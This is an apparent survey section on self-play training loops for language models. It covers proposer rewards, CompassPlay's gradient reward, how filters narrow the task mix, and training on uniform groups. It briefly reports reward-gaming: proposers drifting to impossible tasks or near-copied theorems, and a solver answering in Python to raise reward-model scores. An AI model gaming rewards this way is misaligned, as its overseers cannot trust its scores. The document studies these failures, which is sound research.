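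**Impossible tasks.** Language Self-Play rewards its proposer most for tasks that the solver always fails, and the proposer moved toward such tasks during training. After 500 steps, one task was to explain how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, one was to give instructions for building a submarine that can dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. Kuba and colleagues found that some runs eventually degenerated into nonsense. They added a second score, in which a frozen copy of the original model gives up to seven points for the clarity of the request and the quality of the response. The proposer and solver both receive this score, so the proposer no longer gains from every failure. But five of the seven points depend on the response, so the score also discourages requests that are clear but difficult.

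Skill Self-Play's validity check is stricter, but it shares a weakness with the answer-consistency filter because the proposer gets no reward when its answer is correct but most of the solver's attempts miss it. The check also accepts an ambiguous question if the solver usually interprets it the same way as the proposer.

### Rewarding useful difficulty

A task can be valid, new and moderately difficult but not worth learning. For example, a solver might multiply two long numbers correctly half the time, which would give the proposer R-Zero's full reward, but practising this may do little to improve the solver's reasoning on other tasks.

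*CompassPlay* tries to measure a task's value through gradients. The gradient of a loss shows how each parameter affects it, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. For each proposed task, CompassPlay computes the gradient g of the solver's loss on a correct solution. It computes another gradient, g_ref, for correct solutions to a set of reference problems. A small training step of size η on the proposed task should then lower the reference loss by about

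$$\eta\,\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle$$

where the brackets denote the inner product, which is large when both gradients are large and point the same way. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$r = \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity ranges from 1 for gradients in the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. Dividing by the gradients' lengths stops the proposer from earning more just by writing tasks with large gradients. In CompassPlay, a task can still earn this reward only if the solver sometimes passes and sometimes fails it.

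The main experiment used Absolute Zero's coding tasks and training setup, with 32 problems from MATH and their solutions as the reference set. The proposer never saw these problems, and the solver never trained on them.

| Training method | Coding | Mathematics | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 | 0 |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 | 70 |
| Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 56.9 | 47.7 | 71 |
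| CompassPlay | 58.4 | 50.4 | 95 |

CompassPlay outscored the difficulty reward by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics, averaged over three runs of each. The coding lead is more reliable because the standard deviation across CompassPlay's three runs was only 0.2 points in coding, compared with 2.9 in mathematics, which is more than the lead there.

Computing the gradients also takes time. At 40 GPU hours each, the difficulty reward was ahead of CompassPlay in both coding and mathematics. At about 69 hours, CompassPlay was ahead by only 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. Its advantage therefore comes mainly from continuing to improve late in training.

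A more direct approach, SOAR, trains a copy of the solver on each group of tasks and rewards the proposer for any improvement on reference problems. CompassPlay reimplemented SOAR and used 109 GPU hours for a single run, after which the model scored below the starting model in both subjects. The reimplementation had to change the original method in five ways, so the result is better evidence of how much compute SOAR needs than of how well it can work.

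### What the reference set brings back

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both aim to train without human-written problems. CompassPlay reintroduces some in its reference set, along with correct solutions and a human choice of what the solver should get better at. A pass rate does not reflect that choice. Thirty-two problems are few enough to write by hand, but a set that small may represent the target badly, and the proposer would then learn to write tasks for the wrong target.

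The comparison with Absolute Zero is also uneven, because only CompassPlay had access to mathematics problems. A run that also trained the solver on those 32 problems would show whether using them through gradients works better than training on them directly.

A second experiment, in theorem proving, used no outside solutions. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one. The reference gradient came from the proof of the original theorem, and the easiest way to match it was to copy that theorem. By round 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed. With the difficulty reward, the share of near-copies had fallen below 1% by round 40.

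Multiplying the cosine by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original kept near-copies below 0.5% from round 60 onwards. The solver then proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as it did in 150 with the difficulty reward, using 40% fewer GPU hours. After 150 rounds, it had proved 2,031 of 3,323 theorems, compared with 2,010 with the difficulty reward, so the gain was almost entirely in speed. Each method had only one run.

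*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds human data to R-Zero's loop more directly. The method gives the proposer human-written examples and trains the solver on moderately difficult tasks from both human and generated sets.

### Open-ended tasks

Most of these methods need answers that a program can compare. R-Zero's vote would not work for letters of condolence, because no two would match, and Huang and colleagues list open-ended writing among R-Zero's limitations. Absolute Zero, Skill Self-Play and CompassPlay report results only on tasks with checkable answers.

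Language Self-Play, the exception, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on requests the model wrote itself and used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 to score its responses. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's responses with the original model's on AlpacaEval. Ties counted separately, so a model with no improvement would win about a third of the comparisons.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO on existing instructions | 40.9% |
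| Language Self-Play | 40.6% |
| Language Self-Play without the quality score | 40.1% |
| GRPO, then Language Self-Play | 43.1% |
| GRPO, then Language Self-Play without the quality score | 40.0% |

Requests the model wrote itself worked about as well as existing ones, and adding them afterwards brought a further small gain, but only when the quality score was used. The gain was uneven across the benchmark, with the win rate rising from 28.7% to 46.3% on Vicuna, the conversational part, but falling on Koala, which consists of requests typical of chatbot users. Kuba and colleagues think this is because the proposer tends to write tidy, structured requests. They did not test an untrained proposer, so it is unclear whether the minimax reward helped.

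Other methods train or use a judge inside the loop. *Skill Self-Play* (Huang et al.) cites *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) as an example of self-evolution, in which models write tasks, solve them and evaluate the results. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended generation, and *J-Zero* (2026) develops a judge alongside the proposer and solver. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) warns that the parts of such a loop may adapt to one another while performance on independent measures stagnates or declines.

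Kuba and colleagues saw something similar even with a fixed oracle. With an earlier reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not that helped. Rewards rose with every training method they tried, but AlpacaEval scores did not.

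## How filtering narrows the tasks, and what can restore them

A filter changes the mix of tasks that a policy learns from, even if every task it keeps is sound. A loop might start with programming problems, letters and requests for advice, but train almost entirely on programming a few rounds later. This can happen because tests split rollouts into passes and failures more often than a judge of letters does. Nobody has to intend the change, and the loop's own scores may keep rising meanwhile.

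### The mix that training follows

Let d(x) be the probability that the loop draws task x, and w(x) the probability that it then keeps the task. Training follows the distribution

$$q(x) = \frac{w(x)\,d(x)}{\sum_{x'} w(x')\,d(x')}$$

where the sum over all tasks makes the probabilities add up to 1. A filter that keeps half of every kind of task leaves the mix unchanged. One that keeps 60% of one kind and 10% of another makes the first kind six times as common relative to the second as it was before.

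With dynamic sampling, w(x) is the chance of a mixed group, 1 − p^G − (1−p)^G, where p is the pass rate. The policy produces the rollouts and the oracle judges them, so a change in either can change p and therefore w(x). A task may drop out because the policy has mastered it or because someone has replaced the oracle with a more lenient one.

Some training methods weight tasks without an explicit filter on difficulty. When Zhou and colleagues trained an agent on tasks it had written, their main method was to have it imitate the successful attempts and ignore the rest. A task with a pass rate of 0.9 yields nine times as many examples as one with a pass rate of 0.1, so w(x) effectively equals p.

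Chakma and colleagues counted how often problems of different difficulty contributed to training when the loop discarded uniform groups of eight. On average, an easy problem contributed to 5.26 updates per run, a learnable one to 3.13 and a supposedly unlearnable one to 2.14. If the loop drew every problem equally often, w was about 2.5 times as high for the easy problems as for the "unlearnable" ones. GRPO's division by the standard deviation offsets a little of this, because in mixed groups it scaled up rewards on the "unlearnable" problems by 17% more than on the easy ones.

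These weights apply only to tasks already in the pool. If the oracle cannot score a task, the designers leave it out and d(x) is zero. For example, a loop that compares final numbers never includes a request for a eulogy, so the request is missing without being filtered out or logged. A loop with a judge does include the request, but the filter drops it if the judge gives all eight versions the same verdict. A better filter could restore the request only in the loop with a judge.

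### Three kinds of task over two rounds

In this example with invented numbers, a pool of 1,000 tasks contains 500 code tasks, 300 writing tasks and 200 advice tasks. The filter keeps 60% of the code tasks, 20% of the writing tasks and 10% of the advice tasks, which leaves 300, 60 and 20. The next round generates new tasks from the kept tasks in the same proportions and applies the same filter.

| Kind of task | Starting share | Rate kept | Share after one round | Share after two rounds |
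|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 50% | 0.6 | 79% | 93% |
| Writing | 30% | 0.2 | 16% | 6% |
| Advice | 20% | 0.1 | 5% | 1% |

After n rounds, each share is proportional to wⁿd, so the ratio of code to advice grows sixfold each round, from 2.5 to 15 to 90. A trained proposer could speed this up, since it learns to write more of whatever is rewarded.

The shares keep shrinking only if each round builds on the tasks that survived the previous one. A loop like DAPO, which draws every batch from the same training set, would stay at 79%, 16% and 5% as long as the rates stayed the same.

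In practice, the rates would change as the policy masters code, because more code groups would pass unanimously and the filter would keep fewer of them. If the rate for code fell to 0.1, filtering the original pool would give 38% code, 46% writing and 15% advice. A disagreement filter can therefore reduce a subject's share as well as increase it. But this correction works poorly once the other subjects have almost disappeared. If the rate for code fell to 0.1 after two rounds, filtering the remaining pool would still give 87% code and only 1% advice.

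Filtering causes a problem when the designers wanted the original mix of tasks, because the new mix depends on where the oracle can tell responses apart. Some designers may prefer the narrower mix. Someone building a coding assistant, for example, may be glad to lose the advice tasks.

### Whole-number answers in DAPO

An oracle can shape a task set before any rollouts are filtered. *DAPO* collected mathematics problems for its training set from the web and official competition sites. Some answers were formulas or expressions, which a program can easily misread, so the researchers selected and rewrote problems until every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model changed the question to ask for a + b + c.

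Rewriting preserves some variety, since a geometry problem whose answer contains a square root can stay in the set, whereas a stricter rule would discard it. But the same number can have several forms. For example, if the new question asks for a + b + c where the answer is (a + √b)/c, then (2 + √8)/2 gives 12, while the equal number (1 + √2)/1 gives 4. Unless the question specifies the simplest form, the oracle may reject a correct solution.

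Other mathematics does not fit this format. A proof has no final number, and asking for one would let a policy skip the argument. The researchers report a final set of about 17,000 problems, but not how many they left out or how the topics changed, so we don't know how much this narrowed the tasks.

Their benchmark can't reveal it either, because AIME answers are also whole numbers and the researchers modelled the training set's format on them. A policy could get worse at proofs or at simplifying expressions without scoring lower. The researchers expect the method to transfer readily to other kinds of task, but all their experiments were in mathematics.

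### Eva's drift towards mathematics and code

Eva scores responses with a reward model, so it can accept almost any request. Its mix of prompts changes because it samples some more often than others. In each round of the DPO version, Ye and colleagues sampled a quarter of the prompts, favouring those with large reward gaps, and had a model rewrite them. The next training set contained 80% rewritten prompts and 20% originals.

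Mathematics and coding made up a growing share of the prompts over successive rounds. Ye and colleagues present this as a useful curriculum, since the policy's ratings for coding, mathematics and reasoning on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, also rose gradually. A Gemini model's average rating of the prompts' complexity rose from 2.90 to 3.98 out of 5 over three rounds.

Selection probably caused some of the drift. In the original data, the category with the lowest average score had the largest average gap, so eva would select its prompts more often. But the rewriting instructions also call for more constraints and reasoning steps, which could turn a general request into a technical one. Counting the topics after a run that drew prompts uniformly would separate the two causes.

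The drift doesn't show that the policy got worse at anything. After one round of eva with DPO, scores on six other benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and general knowledge, changed by about 0.6 points or less. The round did not improve grade-school mathematics, where the score fell from 24.6% to 24.3%. None of the six benchmarks measures how well the policy writes letters or gives advice, the skills most likely to suffer if prompts for them become rare.

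### Diversity in Self-Challenging agents

Zhou and colleagues examined whether their strict checks might narrow the task set, since only 5.2% of the drafts from an 8B-parameter Llama model passed. They used the length of the example solution as a measure of difficulty and compared its distribution before and after filtering, using tasks from the online shop. Solution lengths varied widely across the 8B model's drafts, but less among the drafts that passed. When a 70B model wrote the tasks, filtering hardly changed the distribution.

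Zhou and colleagues conclude that the filter removes only poor drafts, which weaker models write more often, and preserves the variety of valid ones. The 70B result supports this conclusion, since the same checks did not narrow the range of tasks written by that stronger model.

A filter can narrow a task set even if it removes only poor drafts. Suppose the 8B model gets each step of an example solution right 90% of the time. A two-step solution then works 81% of the time and a ten-step solution only 35%. The filter would correctly reject the broken drafts, but it would remove far more of the ambitious, many-step ones, including good ideas with one faulty step. Repairing such drafts, as CUA-Gym does, would preserve more of the range of tasks than discarding them.

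Solution length is also a limited measure of diversity, because a set could contain short and long tasks that all involve returning an order. The analysis covers only the validity checks, so a later filter on rollouts could narrow the set again.

A second experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests why variety matters. They trained agents on 200, 400 or 800 tasks in a different environment, where agents use tools for travel planning, DNA sequences, coded messages and trade calculations. Collecting more attempts per task always raised success on the training tasks. It slightly lowered success on the test with 200 tasks, raised it only marginally with 400, and raised it steadily with 800.

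More attempts at the same tasks therefore did not make up for having too few tasks. The researchers attribute the result to diversity and coverage, but the experiment varied only the number of tasks, all of which had passed the filter. Comparing 800 similar tasks with 800 varied ones would test diversity more directly. The filter's strictness still affects how many drafts are needed. At a pass rate of 5.2%, 800 tasks require about 15,400 drafts.

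### What a unanimous pass can hide

Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back from a landlord. The policy's eight responses are all polite, relevant and well organised, but they all cite a legal deadline that applies in a different country. The judge's rubric covers tone, relevance and organisation, so the judge accepts every response. Because all eight get the same verdict, the filter drops the question, just as it would if the policy had answered perfectly.

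The pass rate can't distinguish these two cases. If s is the share of the policy's responses that are truly good, then

$$p = a\,s + b\,(1-s)$$

where a is the probability that the oracle accepts a good response and b the probability that it accepts a bad one. When b is small, p falls as the policy gets worse. If the oracle never notices the fault and otherwise accepts everything, a and b are both 1, and p is 1 whatever the value of s. The chance of a mixed group is then zero.

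Keeping the group would not help GRPO, because the verdicts contain no information about the deadline. The filter does harm indirectly, by replacing the tenant's question with tasks on which the oracle's verdicts differ. A loop that generates new tasks from the surviving ones then produces fewer questions about tenancy. If the loop also removes the question permanently, a better judge introduced later will never evaluate answers to it. In the training log, the question also looks like one the policy has mastered.

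The same thing can happen to a task whose results are mixed at first. Perhaps only five of the eight responses are well organised, and the judge rejects the other three. Training improves the organisation until all eight pass, and the filter then removes the task even though every response still has the wrong deadline. Training this way would tend to remove the faults the judge can detect and leave the others.

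This argument is inferred from how the filter works, not from an experiment. The closest evidence is Liu and colleagues' coding experiment, in which the loop retired more tasks as mastered with loose tests than with strengthened ones. Some of those unanimous passes probably included failures that the loose tests missed. But the two policies were trained separately, so the difference in retired tasks is not an exact count of missed failures. Regrading the retired groups with the stronger tests would provide that count.

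### Rebalancing the task mix

The simplest way to restore the balance between subjects is a quota. In the invented example, a batch with 100 places would reserve 50 for code, 30 for writing and 20 for advice. To fill them, the loop has to try about 83 code tasks, 150 writing tasks and 200 advice tasks, 433 in total. Without quotas, it needs only 263. Keeping the original mix therefore takes about 65% more rollouts. Nearly half of all the rollouts go to advice, which has a fifth of the places.

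A quota controls how many advice tasks enter the batch, but not which ones. If the judge detects poor organisation but misses legal errors, the 20 places go to questions whose responses differ in organisation. Some disagreements may come from the judge's mistakes. Tasks selected because of these mistakes will fill more of a subject's quota when real disagreement in that subject is rarer.

A loop can instead mix in tasks from the original pool. If a fraction λ of each training set comes directly from the pool, the new distribution is

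$$q_\lambda(x) = (1-\lambda)\,q(x) + \lambda\,d(x)$$

so no task's probability can fall below λd(x). With λ at 0.2, the shares in the example after two rounds would be 82% code, 12% writing and 5% advice, where growing only from survivors gave 93%, 6% and 1%. This doesn't restore the original mix, but it stops advice from disappearing.

Eva's 20% share of original prompts works this way. Its online version keeps rewritten prompts in a buffer and draws half of each batch from the buffer and half from the original data. Ye and colleagues also tried drawing 25% or 75% from the buffer. After three times the initial amount of training, the even split scored 62.4% on Arena-Hard, compared with 61.3% and 62.0% for the other two. These differences are small, and a single benchmark doesn't show whether the original prompts preserved skills in neglected subjects. The protection also ends when the original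 data run out, because eva then trains only on the buffer.

*Prompt replay* (2026), a method for GRPO, similarly combines new tasks with reused ones, choosing for reuse those with the strongest training signal. The paper reports that this greatly reduced the number of uniform groups and raised accuracy sooner. The baseline eventually caught up, so focusing on informative tasks saved time in this case but did not lead to a better final model.

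The effect of mixing in other tasks depends on the training method. With a reward model and DPO, nearly every prompt produces a preference pair, so an added request for advice affects the policy. With pass-or-fail verdicts and GRPO, an added task whose rollouts all receive the same verdict contributes at most the gradient from the KL penalty. Mixing can help protect old behaviour in such a loop, but the policy can't learn anything from those tasks while their verdicts stay the same.

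The third option is to reweight the tasks that pass the filter. Multiplying each kept group's contribution by 1/w(x) cancels the filter's effect on average. In the example, each advice group would count ten times, each writing group five times and each code group about 1.7 times. Twenty advice groups would then represent 200, so one odd group could have a large influence. The 380 kept groups would be equivalent to only about 231 equally weighted ones, using the standard formula for effective sample size, (Σv)²/Σv² with weights v. Any false disagreement among the advice tasks would also count ten times.

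Reweighting cannot help where w(x) is zero, because there is nothing to multiply. This is true of the tenant's question, on which the judge accepts everything, and of the tasks that Zhang and Stratos permanently remove as mastered. Using one average weight for all advice has a similar flaw, since it restores the subject's share by giving more weight to whichever advice tasks passed the filter.

### Giving the oracle more to notice

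If the oracle misses a fault, the designers have to change the oracle. For the tenant's question, they could add a rubric criterion requiring any law the response cites to apply where the user lives. This corrects the verdict but may not produce a training signal. If all eight responses cite the wrong deadline, they will now all fail instead of all passing. The policy can learn from the new criterion only once some responses meet it, which might happen, for instance, if the loop samples more responses or shows the policy a correct answer.

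Longer rubrics also introduce more errors. Suppose a response has to meet ten criteria, and the judge wrongly fails a good response on each one 2% of the time, independently. The judge then rejects 18% of good responses, and in a group of eight good responses, some pass and some fail 80% of the time. The filter would therefore keep many tasks that the model has already mastered. Scoring the criteria separately and checking the failures a second time would reduce this problem but require more judgements.

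A learned oracle may also become less reliable as the tasks change. Ye and colleagues kept their reward model fixed, and they note that eva can generate prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on. Arena-Hard scores rose from 60.1% after the first round of eva to 62.0% and then 62.2%, and they list this mismatch as one possible reason for the slowdown. They suggest continuing to train the reward model alongside the policy.

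To find out which criteria are missing, someone has to look at tasks the filter didn't select. One way is to set aside a sample before training starts, never use it as seeds, and test each version of the policy on it with a judge that the loop doesn't use. The sample should come from the requests the designers care about rather than from the loop's pool, which already excludes whatever the oracle can't score. It also needs enough tasks of each kind, since a sample of 100 in the original proportions would contain only 20 requests for advice.

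The choice of test also affects claims about efficiency. Gholipour and colleagues define efficiency as the cost of reaching a target level of quality. This is sensible if the test covers everything the policy is for. If the test contains only code, a filter that discards all the advice tasks may look the most efficient.

In a second kind of audit, the auditor checks a random sample of unanimous passes. If 5% of all unanimous passes hide a fault, a sample of 100 will include at least one of these 99% of the time. If only 1% do, the chance is 63%. The auditor must also recognise the fault, and a second language model with the same gaps in its knowledge of tenancy law would approve the same eight responses. An audit gives the designers a reason to add a criterion, find better reference answers or bring back a subject that has disappeared, but it doesn't train the policy itself.

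### Learning from uniform groups

Some methods try to use the groups that a disagreement filter would discard, most simply by making the rollouts disagree again. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) argues that tasks with uniform verdicts build up during training and reduce its diversity. Its method, ERPO, adjusts each task's sampling temperature based on the task's history. If a higher temperature lowers a pass rate from 0.99 to 0.9, the chance that a group of eight has mixed verdicts rises from 8% to 57%. ERPO improved average accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks. However, more random sampling mainly produces more of the kinds of mistakes that the oracle already recognises, so it would not separate the tenant's eight responses unless some of them happened to fail for another reason.

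In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) train directly on uniform groups, those in which every response passed or every response failed. Their method, RL-ZVP, rewards the responses if they all passed and penalises them if they all failed. The size of the reward or penalty varies from token to token with the policy's entropy. For mixed groups, the method uses ordinary GRPO. On six mathematics benchmarks, it improved accuracy by up to 8.61 points over GRPO and did better than methods that filter out uniform groups.

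Later comparisons by other researchers found much smaller effects. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added RL-ZVP to its own version of GRPO, which also reuses stored prompts, and trained two small Qwen3.5 models. Average scores on text, image and video tasks rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) applied RL-ZVP to Qwen2.5-Math-7B using only groups with uniform verdicts, which isolates the effect of training on them. The average score over seven benchmarks fell from 62.3% to 61.3%. Scores on competition mathematics barely changed, and most of the loss came from GPQA and a test of logical reasoning.

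*Beyond Entropy* attributes the weak result to entropy itself, which measures how uncertain the policy is about a token but not whether the token helps or harms the solution. Both papers propose rival methods, so the researchers had less reason to tune RL-ZVP carefully. Still, the results suggest the original gain depends a good deal on the model and the rest of the training setup.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, get their training signal from the content of each attempt. Their method, SRD, adds a second exercise to ordinary training:

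1. The policy attempts a task, and the oracle judges the attempt.
2. The policy sees only the task and its setting, and predicts what might go wrong.
3. A copy of the policy also sees the finished attempt, the correct answer and, where available, a note on the error. It assigns its own probabilities to each token of the prediction.
4. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards those of the better-informed copy.

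The exercise does not compare rollouts with each other, so it works even when all of them fail. For successful rollouts, the policy can instead predict what knowledge the task will require.

To test SRD on uniform groups, the researchers turned off dynamic sampling and trained four sizes of Qwen3.5 on code. Uniform groups made up 98.0%, 39.1%, 37.0% and 41.3% of all groups, from the weakest model to the strongest. Over the same range, unanimous failures fell from 98.0% to 13.4% of all groups, while unanimous passes rose from zero to 27.9%. The strongest model wasted slightly more of its rollouts than the middle two, and about two-thirds of its uniform groups were unanimous passes.

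The effect was largest for the weakest model, which has two billion parameters. With ordinary training, its success rate never exceeded 1.6% and ended at 0.0%. With SRD and the same number of rollouts, it reached 60.6%. These rates were measured during training, not on a separate test. The copy that guides the policy also sees correct answers, so SRD had more information than the baseline, which could use those answers only for pass-or-fail grading. The result shows that a loop can learn from unanimous failures if it has good reference answers.

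The evidence is weaker for unanimous passes. In the mathematics experiments, adding the exercise for successful attempts raised scores by less than half a point in two cases and lowered them below the baseline in two others. On ALFWorld, a simulated household environment, the exercise raised the success rate from 71.0% to 75.4% when combined with GRPO, but lowered it from 68.5% to 55.9% with another training objective. Each result comes from one training run, and Zhang and colleagues used only the exercise for failures in their main experiments.

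These methods also rely on the oracle's verdict to determine how to train on a uniform group. In the tenant's case, GRPO would not update on the eight responses, whereas RL-ZVP would reward all of them and make the wrong deadline more likely. SRD would treat them as successes and train the policy to anticipate the knowledge they used. A correct reference answer might reveal the mistake, but open-ended requests rarely come with one. It would be sensible to audit a sample of unanimous passes before a loop rewards them.
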